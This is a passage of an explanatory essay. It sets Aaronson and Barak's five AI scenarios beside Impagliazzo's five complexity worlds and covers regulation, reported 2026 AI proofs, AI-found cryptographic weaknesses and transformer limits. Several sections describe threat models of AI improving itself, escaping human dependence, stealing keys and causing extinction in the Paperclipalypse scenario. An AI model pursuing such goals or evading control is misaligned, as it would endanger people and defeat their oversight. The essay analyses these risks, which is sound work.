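# Is AI's future fixed by mathematical limits or by social and legal choices?

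## The question and the five AI scenarios behind it

In April 2023 the theoretical computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak published *Five Worlds of AI*, a short essay that sorts the possible futures of AI into five scenarios. They modeled it on Russell Impagliazzo's 1995 description of five worlds that differ in how hard certain computational problems are. Impagliazzo's worlds correspond to mutually exclusive mathematical conjectures, so people cannot choose which one is real. Aaronson and Barak wrote that the question for Impagliazzo's worlds is "which world have we Platonically always lived in, without knowing it?"

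They thought AI was different because its effect on the world would depend partly on mathematical limits and what computers can do, and partly on what people discover and how societies and their laws respond. Since the scenarios depend on more than what machines can do, they concluded that humanity could move from one scenario to another over time.

Both claims bear on whether the question "what will AI do?" already has an answer, which it makes sense to find out and prepare for, or whether people partly decide the answer. If they do, a forecast can mislead them into waiting for something they could have decided. The mathematician and computer scientist Mark Braverman made this complaint about his own field in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (2026), after AI systems had proved several famous conjectures. He wrote that asking what will happen to mathematics "casts us as spectators".

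Most of the systems in the debate are language models, programs that assign probabilities to the next piece of a text and write by choosing one piece after another. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the model to improve its predictions on a large body of text. Compute is the amount of calculation needed to train or run a model, and it requires chips, electricity and money. Aaronson compared successive OpenAI models in his February 2024 talk *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*. GPT-2 struggled with grade-school mathematics, while GPT-4 could probably pass most undergraduate mathematics and science classes, and the biggest differences between them were the amounts of compute and training data. When he and Barak drew up their scenarios, it was an open question how long such improvement would continue.

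### What separates the scenarios

The five scenarios differ first in whether AI progress stalls, which happens in one of them. Of the other four, civilization recognizably continues in two and doesn't in the other two. Each pair has one scenario that goes well for people and one that goes badly.

| Scenario | Does AI run out of steam? | Does civilization recognizably continue? | How people fare |
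|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | Yes | Yes | Limited good, limited harm |
| Futurama | No | Yes | Better on the whole |
| AI-Dystopia | No | Yes | Markedly worse |
| Singularia | No | No | Abundance under benevolent AIs |
| Paperclipalypse | No | No | Extinction |

Aaronson and Barak chose extreme cases on purpose. They assigned no probabilities, and they allowed that the real future might be a mixture or something they had not described.

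In AI-Fizzle, AI takes over some jobs and raises productivity but disappoints the expectations of 2023. The cause could be technical or political. If the data and computation that AI needs rise steeply with performance and reliability, humans may remain cheaper and more energy-efficient in most jobs, and an AI worth far more than it costs may stay a couple of decades away, like nuclear fusion. As for politics, many would argue that nuclear power fell short of its promise mostly for sociopolitical reasons, and Aaronson and Barak ask whether AI might also fizzle "by political fiat".

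When a reader asked how likely a fizzle was, Aaronson explained more specifically how one could happen. Developers were already training models on nearly the whole public internet, so extra compute might soon yield only systems that recombine what they have read. An AI able to discover revolutionary new science might need a different approach altogether. But he also pointed to the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, where models seemed to gain more understanding from the same amount of text when trained with more compute. He said there might be a ceiling, but no one knew where it was.

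Events have weakened the part of this argument about discovery. Aaronson (2026) reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that Anthropic's AI models proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers, in November 2026, in 17.4 million lines of computer-checkable code. The argument about cost is separate, because a system can do extraordinary mathematics at a price that makes no sense for ordinary office work. OpenAI spent at least $15 million on compute for its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, according to Aaronson (2026) in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*.

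The boundary of AI-Fizzle is also unclear. *AI-Fizzle*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, defines it as AI having a smaller overall effect than the industrial or computer revolution. Yet in his 2024 talk, Aaronson described a fizzle after which language models might still be as transformative as the internet. Barak suggested that changes in world economic output might help tell the levels apart.

The second split is over whether AI stays dependent on people. In Futurama and AI-Dystopia, AI does much of the work of human experts at a small fraction of the cost, but people still use it as a tool. In Singularia and Paperclipalypse, greater ability no longer takes ever more data and computation, and AI no longer needs people to provide its data, hardware or energy. It improves itself, develops new science and pursues goals in the physical world, so humans share the planet with something like a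 new species.

Human choices affect that boundary, even though it looks purely technical. John Lawrence Aspden, a commenter on the essay, could not picture intelligent agents being content to serve as tools, but he could "absolutely see humans turning intelligent tools into agents". If he is right, Futurama lasts only as long as people don't turn those tools into agents.

Aaronson and Barak give Futurama and AI-Dystopia similar technical assumptions but opposite results. In Futurama, AI helps to reduce poverty and spreads access to food, healthcare and education. In AI-Dystopia, it multiplies surveillance by governments and companies and enriches a tiny elite while many people lose their jobs. It also removes an old protection against tyranny, the ability of soldiers and officials to refuse orders. Which scenario occurs depends on institutions, meaning the laws, agencies, company rules and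 settled practices that shape how people use a capability. Another commenter posted a passage by the economist Dean Baker that makes this point about inequality. Baker argued that fortunes from technology rest on patents, copyrights and enforceable non-disclosure agreements, and asked readers to imagine how rich Bill Gates would be if all Microsoft software were free.

The labels also depend on judgement. The essay concedes that some people could call a future Futurama while others called the same future AI-Dystopia, much as people now disagree about industrial capitalism. Aaronson added in the comments that dystopian scenarios usually assume, without saying so, that society is already a dystopia because the wrong people hold power, and that AI would give them more. Readers with opposite politics disagree about who the wrong people are.

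Singularia and Paperclipalypse differ in the goals of their AIs. The second name comes from a thought experiment about a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, and humans are in its way. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, objected in the comments that an AI could be dangerous without having a single weird goal. It might have thousands of desires, most of them easy to satisfy, and still be deadly if satisfying the rest used up all the nearby galaxies and none of them included human happiness. Barak answered that humans have learned to preserve species and resources because they cannot foresee what will be useful, and that an AI facing an uncertain future would have the same reason for restraint.

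Another reader, lewikee, held that nearly all such futures would be Paperclipalypse without a great deal of work on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Aaronson replied that this treats a future AI as a more or less random draw from all possible minds. In complexity theory, he pointed out, a random function has many properties that almost no function people care about has. An AI that humans build and train on human writing may be just as unusual among possible minds. He concluded that nobody could put odds on whether such an AI would be safe. On this account, the outcome depends heavily on how people build the systems, and luck may also play a large part.

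### How much regulation matters

Aaronson and Barak think the value of regulation depends heavily on which scenario one expects. In AI-Fizzle it matters little. In Futurama its main purpose is to prevent a slide into AI-Dystopia, through antitrust and open-science rules that stop a few companies or governments from holding all the power. These rules would spread AI development more than restrict it, though Aaronson and Barak also mention trials before mass release, as for drugs, and some delay in publishing new systems. Anyone certain of Singularia would see no need for rules, except perhaps to speed its arrival.

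In the Paperclipalypse scenario, almost any rule might be futile. If nearly anyone with a few billion dollars could build a self-improving AI, without the exotic materials that nuclear weapons require, they saw little hope in anything short of the worldwide, militarily enforced shutdown that Yudkowsky advocated. Ordinary regulation would delay the catastrophe by perhaps a few years. A reader named Bruno thought they had undervalued that delay, since a terminally ill patient would regard a few extra years as an enormous gain.

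A commenter called Jisk raised a more damaging objection, that the measures suited to Futurama would be catastrophic if superintelligence were coming. Jisk argued that antitrust law and open science would keep many developers closely matched, and each would do as little safety checking as possible to get ahead. Aaronson agreed that different expectations can justify opposite rules. Since experts disagreed about where the world was heading, he wanted the world to move slowly and cautiously with AI regulation.

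Aaronson's caution has since shifted to AI itself. In his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, he wrote that governments need to approach AI more cautiously. By October 2026, in *The Mathocalypse*, he wanted mathematicians and computer scientists to press the companies to pace AI progress by deliberately delaying more capable systems.

Aaronson and Barak ask how useful regulation would be within each scenario, but by their own account regulation also helps determine which scenario arrives. If AI fizzles because governments stop it, regulation was decisive in a scenario where Aaronson and Barak rate it unimportant. Commenters on the essay mostly overlooked this difficulty.

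### Four meanings of "fixed"

People who call the future of AI fixed may mean any of four things, and evidence for one can give no support to the others.

Some statements can be proved. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s that Aaronson (2026) explained in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The conjecture concerns two quantities computed from an n × n grid of numbers. The determinant adds certain products of the entries and subtracts others, while the permanent adds all of those products. The number of additions and multiplications needed for the determinant grows only as a polynomial in n, such as n³. For the permanent, Anthropic's proof shows that the number grows at least as fast as exp(c·(log n)^(4/3)) for some positive constant c. Any polynomial n^k equals exp(k·log n), and (log n)^(4/3) eventually outgrows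 every fixed multiple of log n, so no polynomial number of operations is enough.

This is a mathematical limit, meaning a bound that follows from a theorem and that no budget, statute, or other decision can change as long as the theorem's assumptions are met. This result, for example, excludes number systems in which 1 + 1 = 0, where plus and minus are the same, so the permanent equals the determinant.

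Physical laws fix other things. A commenter called "bystander" argued that Singularia and Paperclipalypse "require free lunch", since an AI can do nothing without energy and matter. The programmer geohot (2026), in *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence*, similarly insists that machines obey the same laws of nature as everything else, and adds that a chip takes three months to make. Conservation of energy will not change, but the time needed to make a chip is a practical limit, one set by cost, data, energy or hardware, and can change with techniques and prices. Aaronson replied to bystander that agriculture and the steam engine also left behind a world with limits, but with "totally different ones from the old limits". Physics rules out some stories about AI, but it does not by itself keep the world in the Futurama scenario.

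Incentives can also force a path, when nature permits others but the people involved have strong reasons to stay on this one. Asked about jobs going to cheaper machines, Aaronson replied that there is no "capitalism czar" whom workers could overthrow. Individuals freely choose to buy AI products and services, and their purchases together produce the result. Barak expected politicians to speed AI up where it helped their country compete and to stop it where it threatened jobs or entrenched interests. This sense of "fixed" is weaker than proof or physics because incentives can slow AI as well as speed it up, and a new tax or liability rule changes them even if no single buyer or company could.

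Last, even an avoidable outcome may be hard to reverse once it has happened. A commenter named Christopher imagined a dictator who sets up a fully automatic police state, which carries on after he dies with no eligible successor. This is lock-in, where the present arrangement has become very hard or impossible to leave. Extinction is the extreme case. A pleasant future could lock in too. In *My Optimistic Vision for 2050*, a talk to students at MIT, Aaronson pictured a benevolent superintelligence that lets people live as they like but doesn't let them build an AI capable of overthrowing it. The possibility of lock-in somewhat weakens the essay's claim that humanity could shift between worlds, since some shifts might be irreversible.

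### Is this a good way to divide the future?

The sharpest criticism in the comments came from Daniel Paleka. He wrote that the essay sorts outcomes and describes one typical world for each, and that the categories look well separated because these typical worlds are far apart. The worlds that lead to those outcomes may not be separated at all. Two that differ in "a single decision made by a single human somewhere" might end in entirely different places. Suppose, for illustration, that two countries have the same AI systems and nearly the same parliaments, but a law against mass surveillance passes by a single vote in one and fails by a single vote in the other. Decades later, one might resemble Futurama and the other AI-Dystopia, and nobody could have known from a list of outcomes that the vote was what to watch. Paleka concluded that the classification gives no actionable information.

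Paleka repeated the comment under *Five Worlds of AI by Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak*, a LessWrong post about the essay, and noted that neither author had replied. Another reader there defended the essay as an important contribution at the time because it laid out the extreme cases more clearly.

Paleka's conclusion goes a little too far, since the essay does say which rules would suit which scenario. But using that advice requires knowing which scenario applies, and Jisk's objection shows how much harm a wrong guess could do. A narrower version of Paleka's point is still serious. Anyone who wants to influence AI's future needs to know which decisions lead to which scenario, and the essay's five descriptions don't provide that information.

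Aaronson suggested, in his exchange with bystander and not in answer to Paleka, that the scenarios are points on a continuum, so that a sufficiently extreme Futurama is effectively Singularia and a sufficiently extreme AI-Dystopia is effectively Paperclipalypse. This does not resolve Paleka's worry, because small decisions can still move the world a long way along the continuum. Bystander accepted the continuum only from the standpoint of someone without power, for whom the two bad scenarios might feel much alike, but wrote that what one would have to do about them is completely different.

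Aaronson now places the present much further along that continuum than he once did. In 2023 he told a reader that the world then was by definition most similar to AI-Fizzle, because the scenarios are defined by how much they differ from the present. In September 2026 he wrote that the Singularity "has already started" and is "wildly unevenly distributed", with enormous uncertainty about what the rest of people's lives will look like. A reader named Jonathan had suggested in 2023 that low, medium and high capability are phases the world passes through, with good and bad versions of the later two. That reading fits Aaronson's change of view better than treating the scenarios as five separate outcomes.

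Others have divided the possible futures differently. Malcolm S, another commenter, charted the scenarios by how much changes and how good the change is, and found that none covered enormous change of mixed value. Fernando Borretti (2026), in *Possible Futures*, asks whether AI ever becomes massively better than humans at almost all cognitive tasks, and if so, how many such systems there will be and whether they follow their operators' intentions or an impersonal set of values. His scheme has several branches for who controls the machines, while Aaronson and Barak treat control mainly as the difference between Futurama and AI-Dystopia. Neither scheme is wrong, since they differ in which distinctions their makers thought most important.

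Deciding which scenario has come about would take judgement, whereas a proof would settle which of Impagliazzo's worlds we live in. A reader from the forecasting site Metaculus proposed that Aaronson, Barak and a third person vote on the scenarios at some future date, so that forecasters could predict the vote. Aaronson declined, but in January 2024 Metaculus opened the question *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?*, which is due to close at the end of 2049.

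## Impagliazzo's five worlds: a question only mathematics can settle

Impagliazzo's worlds all depend on the difference between finding a solution and checking one. Complexity theorist Lance Fortnow illustrates it in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on Computational Complexity, the blog he writes with Bill Gasarch. Suppose an employee at Meta has to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Checking a proposed group means looking up 44,850 pairs, which a computer does in a moment. Finding such a group is much harder, because there are far too many groups to try and nobody knows a significantly faster method than trying them.

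P is the class of problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, such as n² or n³. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Everything in P is also in NP, and the P versus NP question is whether the two classes are the same. Tens of thousands of problems, including finding large groups of friends and planning the shortest tour of a list of cities, are NP-complete, so a fast algorithm for any one of them would give a fast algorithm for everything in NP.

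The P versus NP question concerns the worst case. If P ≠ NP, every fast algorithm for an NP-complete problem fails on some inputs, but those inputs might be so rare that nobody encounters them. A problem is hard on average if there is a quick way to generate inputs on which fast algorithms regularly fail. In *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*, Impagliazzo (1995) urged his colleagues to study average-case hardness, since two problems can both be NP-complete while only one is difficult in practice.

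Secrecy requires something stronger still, a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse on typical inputs. The usual candidate is multiplication. Multiplying 83 by 97 to get 8,051 is quick by hand, but recovering 83 and 97 from 8,051 means trying one divisor after another. For primes several hundred digits long, no publicly known method can recover them from their product on an ordinary computer in any useful time, though no one has proved that such a method doesn't exist. Public-key encryption lets two strangers agree on a secret even if an eavesdropper hears everything they send. In RSA, the recipient publishes the product of two large primes and keeps the primes private. Anyone can use the product to encrypt a message, and the recipient uses the primes to decrypt it.

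### From Algorithmica to Cryptomania

Public-key encryption requires one-way functions, one-way functions require problems that are hard on average, and such problems require P ≠ NP. Impagliazzo's five worlds differ in how many of these four conditions hold, from none to all.

| World | P ≠ NP? | NP problems hard on average? | One-way functions? | Public-key encryption? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | No | No | No | No |
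| Heuristica | Yes | No | No | No |
| Pessiland | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Minicrypt | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cryptomania | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Impagliazzo explained the worlds through a contest between the young mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss and Professor Grouse, the teacher who supposedly told Gauss's class to add the numbers from 1 to 100. To get revenge, Grouse needs a problem that Gauss can't solve but whose answer Grouse can show the class.

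In Algorithmica, Gauss turns the method of checking an answer into a method of finding it, so Grouse can't win. Chip designers get optimal layouts as soon as they define what counts as optimal. A computer finds a proof of any theorem in roughly the time it takes to write the proof down. It learns a skill by searching for the simplest program that reproduces an expert's examples, and Impagliazzo imagined a computer learning to recognize grammatical English this way, from samples alone. But the same learning methods could break any code and imitate any person or machine, so nobody could keep a digital secret, and people could prove their identity only by physical means.

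Heuristica has hard problems, but finding one takes about as long as solving it. Grouse might need a week to find a problem that would occupy Gauss for more than a day. For a single problem, this seems almost as good as Algorithmica, but the delays compound when each solution suggests the next problem. Suppose that solving a problem takes twice as long as thinking it up. After the first problem, the total time spent is three times what it took to think it up. The second problem has taken all of that time to reach, so solving it triples the total again. After ten problems, the total is 59,049 times what it took to think up the first.

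Impagliazzo considered Pessiland the worst of the five worlds. Grouse can easily produce problems that Gauss can't solve, but Grouse can't solve them either, because nobody can generate a hard problem together with its answer. Most tasks have no quick solution, and the difficulty can't be used to keep secrets, because a legitimate user has to know something that an eavesdropper can't work out.

In Minicrypt, Grouse finally wins because he can choose an answer first and then apply a one-way function to it to create the problem. People can sign digital messages, and two people who already share a small secret can talk privately over a public line. Strangers have no way to talk privately over that line, and nobody can hold a secure election over public channels.

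Cryptomania removes that restriction. Grouse and a favorite student can talk openly in front of Gauss and still agree on a problem that only they can answer. Secure electronic voting and anonymous digital cash become possible in principle. Impagliazzo considered this world the closest to ours, although he called the existence of public-key cryptography "fragile at best". He also thought that in Cryptomania social and political processes would mostly determine how much privacy people have. For example, some forms of electronic money protect anonymity better than others, and choosing the standard is a political decision.

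He also had to make several simplifying assumptions for each world's name to describe what life there would be like. He assumed that if a fast algorithm exists, people know it. He ignored the difference between a practical algorithm and one that takes n^100 steps, which is polynomial but needs 10^100 steps for an input of length ten. He set aside algorithms that are fast only for some input sizes, which he said would move people back and forth between worlds as technology advanced. He left open whether the computers were ordinary or quantum, although Peter Shor had shown in 1994 that a quantum computer could factor large numbers quickly. The theorems stay the same whatever people do, but if no one in Algorithmica had found a usable algorithm, people there would live as though they were in a different world.

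### What AI systems proved in 2026

In autumn 2026, AI models settled several of the best-known questions in complexity theory. On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, including proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture and of L = BPL.

The Unique Games Conjecture concerns equations of the form x − y = b, in arithmetic that wraps around at a prime number p, as hours do on a clock. Suppose some choice of values satisfies 99% of the equations. The conjecture is that finding values that satisfy even 1% is NP-hard when p is large enough, according to complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz's summary in Aaronson's *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category* (2026). NP-hard means at least as hard as every problem in NP. If the conjecture is true, then for many optimization problems it is also NP-hard to get even slightly closer to the best answer than a standard approximation method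 does.

This theorem shows that if P ≠ NP, no fast algorithm can reliably find those better approximations. If P = NP, the theorem remains true, but all of these tasks are easy because everything in NP is. The theorem therefore holds in all five worlds and doesn't show that P ≠ NP.

L is the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. BPL is the same class for computers that may also toss coins and make occasional errors. OpenAI's proof that L = BPL means that coin tosses don't let a computer with so little memory solve any more problems. But such a computer has only polynomially many possible states, and an ordinary algorithm can work through them all in polynomial time. Everything in L and BPL was therefore already in P, and we learn nothing from the proof about the harder problems in NP. Fortnow (2026) wrote in *Open No More*,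 the day after the release, that none of OpenAI's results brought us any closer to resolving P versus NP.

The November proof of VP ≠ VNP covers only computations built from addition and multiplication, so it is less relevant here than it looks. In *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow explained how much weaker these might be than ordinary computing. Deciding whether a simple logical formula can ever be true is NP-complete. The algebraic version, deciding whether a computation ever gives anything but zero, is easy because substituting random numbers almost always reveals the answer. The natural translation of VP ≠ VNP into ordinary computing would be weaker than the claim that NP problems have no small circuits, and even that translation doesn't follow from the new theorem. *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (Naru News, 2026) noted that a proof of a strengthened P ≠ NP would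 give VP ≠ VNP, but the reverse isn't known to follow.

Progress on the permanent was still startlingly fast. In August an OpenAI model had proved only that computing it requires slightly more than n² operations, a result Aaronson discussed in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*. A commenter called Tuque Offsets pointed out that the method couldn't separate the permanent from quantities that are easy to compute, so it was unlikely to lead to a proof of VP ≠ VNP. The criticism was fair, but less than four months later Anthropic and OpenAI had proved the full theorem by a different method.

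In October OpenAI's model also found an unexpected algorithm for 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each of n variables to meet a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi had conjectured in 1999 that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn) for some positive constant c. Many other results depended on this conjecture, called the exponential-time hypothesis. The new algorithm refutes it, with a running time of about 2^(n·log log n/√log n), up to a constant factor in the exponent, as described in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

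That is still far from polynomial time. If the constant is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the exponent for a million variables is about 97% of n. The algorithm also doesn't improve on known methods for the traveling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

These discoveries barely changed Aaronson's view of P versus NP. He wrote in November that the failure of the exponential-time hypothesis had lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%, and that the proof of VP ≠ VNP had raised it to 96%. His numbers are a judgement, but they show that a year of major theorems revealed little about which of the five worlds we live in.

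### Fortnow's doubts and the months that followed

On June 10, before most of these results, Fortnow (2026) wrote in *Respect the P v NP Problem* that he would not see P versus NP settled in his lifetime "by man or machine". An AI model had just disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points, but Fortnow saw a huge gap between such problems and the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each. He added that AI had made no progress on hundreds of other problems, and that he couldn't even get an AI to write a complete computer-checked proof of a trivial fact about P.

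The chasm closed before the summer ended. On September 1 Gasarch told Fortnow that he would blog about AI mathematics once AI solved a Millennium problem, and both agreed this might take a while. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution a week later, as Gasarch ruefully recorded in *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations* (2026). The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Gasarch's forecast for the Unique Games Conjecture had also been wrong. He recalled in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) that in January 2026 he had expected it to take another 10 to 20 years.

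Fortnow's doubt about formal proofs also held up poorly. In October he drafted the Computational Complexity post *Complexity and Lean* (2026), which explains why statements about complexity classes take so much work to write in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Before the post appeared, OpenAI released a Lean proof of L = BPL, and Fortnow added a note suggesting that readers might ignore the whole post.

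His central doubt has held up so far. P versus NP was still open on December 3, 2026, when Fortnow repeated that he expected no proof in his lifetime. Aaronson noted that OpenAI's October list also lacked a proof of P = BPP (the claim that randomness adds no power to polynomial-time computing), "surely not for lack of trying". OpenAI's model had solved fewer than 10% of the roughly 4,000 problems it attempted, which fits Fortnow's remark about unreported failures.

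He has a mathematical reason for singling out P versus NP. To prove P ≠ NP, mathematicians must rule out every possible fast algorithm, including ones nobody would think of. The main way to handle arbitrary algorithms is to simulate them. A related technique, diagonalization, constructs a problem that every algorithm in a list gets wrong on at least one input. But mathematicians have proved that these techniques can't settle P versus NP on their own. The proofs of VP ≠ VNP end with a diagonalization, but Fortnow saw nothing in them that could handle the full power of ordinary computation.

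A commenter on the June post answered that having to rule out infinitely many algorithms is not an obstacle in itself. Alan Turing ruled out infinitely many when he proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it halts. Another commenter replied that proving that no algorithm ever succeeds is easier than proving that none succeeds quickly. In December a reader named Patrick challenged Fortnow's confidence about time. If AI can soon compress centuries of mathematical research into months, he argued, then doubting that AI will find a proof amounts to doubting that humans would find one in hundreds of years.

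Patrick's objection is persuasive against any forecast based on how slowly humans have worked, but it doesn't supply the missing idea. A public project that began on November 22 shows that effort doesn't guarantee progress. In *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, Maier (2026) reported 117 AI agents and 457 computer-checked lemmas after about twenty hours, but found no sign that an answer was closer.

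### Optiland

Fortnow's main argument about AI doesn't depend on who is right about the proof. He calls the present "Optiland", a place where AI and other advances in computing provide most of the practical benefits people expected from P = NP while encryption still works. He made the argument in a 2022 article, when he thought AI was far from even filling in the details of his own proofs. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he admitted that he had failed to imagine AI models finding the proofs themselves within five years. He also struggled to name anything besides codebreaking that would still need P = NP.

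Impagliazzo's description of Algorithmica supports Fortnow to a surprising extent. Computers can now do some of what it describes, such as learning English from examples and finding proofs of famous theorems, even though nobody has proved P = NP. Optimization software had also been getting closer to Algorithmica. Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) describes tools that solve or closely approximate many practical cases of NP-complete problems, including satisfiability and the traveling salesman problem. Fortnow now teaches students to respond to NP-completeness by trying other approaches, rather than giving up as textbooks once suggested.

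A fast algorithm for an NP-complete problem would work on every input, but Optiland has no such guarantee. If a model solves a tenth of the open problems it tries, its users cannot know in advance which tenth. Fortnow would prefer P = NP with a practical algorithm, because it would speed up the search for cures without the worry that AI systems "might rise up against us". Gasarch doubted that civilization would get through the period after such a discovery in good shape, because existing encryption would fail.

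Encryption is also where Optiland looks least secure. In July 2026 researchers at Anthropic used its Claude Mythos Preview model to find a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed system for digital signatures, and an improved attack on a shortened version of the widely used cipher AES. Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) that neither result affected any system in use. Against the smallest test version of HAWK, the attack finds a secret key in about 2^38 operations, where earlier methods took about 2^64, or 67 million times as many. Birch's *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (2026) reports that HAWK had survived two years of expert review, and that its designers withdrew it from the US government's selection process after the attack was found.

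Rumors spread in November that AI had broken RSA. Martin (2026) reported on December 1, in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, that they were false. Anthropic had instead published four papers on lattice-based encryption, which newer standards use to resist quantum computers. One described a better attack for a future quantum computer, but the attack would need more operations than there are atoms in the universe. The other three supported the security of lattice-based systems.

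A more serious disclosure followed on December 5, when Anthropic and OpenAI stated that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to Tangermann (2026), in *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption*, the *New York Times* then reported that AI models had found a major vulnerability in elliptic curve cryptography, which protects web browsing, messaging and banking apps. Anthropic had reportedly known of it since at least October, and OpenAI had replicated it in November. If the report is right, AI has undermined a very widely used encryption assumption.

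Even that wouldn't take us out of Cryptomania. To show that we live in another of the five worlds, someone would have to defeat every possible method by which strangers can agree on a secret, and lattice-based methods remain a candidate. The situation was worse in 1995, when Impagliazzo warned that fast algorithms for factoring and one closely related problem would leave no candidate. In 2026 AI changed what people knew, but any flaw in elliptic curve cryptography had been there throughout the decades when people trusted it.

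### Crossing the two sets of worlds

Pairing Impagliazzo's five worlds with Aaronson and Barak's five AI scenarios gives 25 combinations, such as Pessiland with Futurama. Proving which complexity world we live in would eliminate 20 of them, but the remaining five would include every AI scenario. Excluding a scenario would also require a proof that it can't happen in that world.

Algorithmica with AI-Fizzle is the pair most open to such an argument. If computers could quickly find proofs, optimal designs and programs that reproduce human skills, it's hard to see how AI could disappoint. But P = NP alone wouldn't guarantee that speed, because the fastest algorithm might take n^100 steps, or the proof might show that a fast algorithm exists without providing a usable one. A proof that came with a practical algorithm could rule out a fizzle caused by a lack of computing power. Governments could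 still ban the algorithm's use, though, and AI-Fizzle explicitly allows for a political cause.

The other scenarios all fit Algorithmica. In Futurama, people would have to protect their bank accounts with physical identification and guarded cables. The rulers of an AI-Dystopia could read everyone's messages, though their own files would be exposed to anyone who could reach them remotely. Singularia and Paperclipalypse are both possible because a fast search algorithm finds whatever passes the test it receives. If someone could write an exact, quickly checkable test for a benevolent AI, Algorithmica would make it easy to find a design that passed, provided one existed, but P = NP wouldn't help anyone decide what the test should be.

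Heuristica doesn't rule out either scenario in which AI improves itself. The time to solve a chain of problems can triple with every step, but this describes only how quickly Heuristica's guarantee weakens. The problems in AI research may not become that hard, and an AI could still improve itself by methods that come with no guarantee.

Pessiland has no general method for solving most problems, but Impagliazzo expected progress there to look much as it did in the real world, with people studying each problem and settling for imperfect shortcuts. Neural networks, which underlie today's language models, are such shortcuts. In Pessiland, they could stall or transform society for better or worse.

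The bad outcomes remain possible even in Minicrypt or Cryptomania, where people can keep secrets from any computer. An oppressive government can ban encryption, seize phones or put cameras in the street. A hostile AI could steal a key without solving any hard mathematical problem. Before it weakened HAWK, Anthropic's model had already found flaws in widely used encryption software that were caused by programmers' mistakes. An AI could also cause extinction without reading anyone's messages.

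So a theorem about these complexity classes would exclude any of the 25 pairs only by showing that we don't live in that pair's complexity world. The most likely such theorem, P ≠ NP, would remove only the Algorithmica row. It would mean that every fast algorithm for an NP-complete problem fails on some inputs, but it would leave open how often those inputs arise and how large they must be before the difficulty matters. A delivery company needs good routes for its own vans, not the shortest route on every possible map, and the hard cases behind the Unique Games theorem may never appear in its deliveries.

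Humans can't quickly solve every NP-complete problem either, yet they have built cities, run police states and invented nuclear weapons. An AI that takes over a person's or a government's work only has to do it better or more cheaply than the people who do it now.

Average-case limits can matter more, especially for secrecy. If someone proved that no efficient algorithm can break a particular public-key system, then no AI, however intelligent, could break it efficiently, provided the keys were long enough and the programmers had made no mistakes. But such a proof would also show that P ≠ NP, so it is at least as hard to find as a solution to P versus NP, which Fortnow expects never to see.

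## Proven limits of language models, and how design choices changed their effect

Theorems about language models usually apply to a particular way of building or training a model, and engineers can choose a different way. A proof that P ≠ NP, by contrast, would apply to every algorithm. Two of the best-known theorems about language models limit what a model can work out before it answers and how rarely it can make things up. Both are true, but developers can avoid much of their effect.

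### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. It passes these lists through a fixed stack of layers. For each position in the text, a layer takes a weighted average of information from other positions and does a short calculation with it. The layer does this for all positions at the same time, which makes it practical to train transformers on enormous amounts of text.

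In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that this design limits what transformers can compute by comparing them to circuits built from threshold gates. A threshold gate takes any number of inputs, each 0 or 1, and checks whether at least (or at most) a certain number of them are 1. The depth of a circuit is the longest chain of gates between input and output. TC0 is the class of problems that threshold circuits can solve when the number of gates grows only polynomially with the input's length and the depth stays constant.

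Threshold circuits can calculate weighted averages in constant depth, so they can reproduce a transformer layer. They can also reproduce a fixed number of layers in constant depth. A transformer that answers immediately after reading its input can therefore solve only problems in TC0.

The proof assumes that the numbers inside the model have a precision limited to a number of bits proportional to log n for an input of n tokens. Adding precision doesn't obviously avoid the limit, since *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extends the bound to precision far beyond practical levels. Less precision makes the limit tighter. Li, Liu and colleagues studied models that use a constant number of bits and round after every addition, as real chips do, in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024). In one pass, such models can't tell whether an arbitrarily long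 string contains an even number of 1s.

Tracking a series of swaps is a simple task that probably lies outside TC0. Suppose five cups labeled A to E stand in a row, and someone swaps the cups in two positions at a time.

| Positions swapped | Row afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 and 3 | B C A D E |
| 3 and 5 | B C E D A |
| 1 and 4 | D C E B A |
| 2 and 5 | D A E B C |

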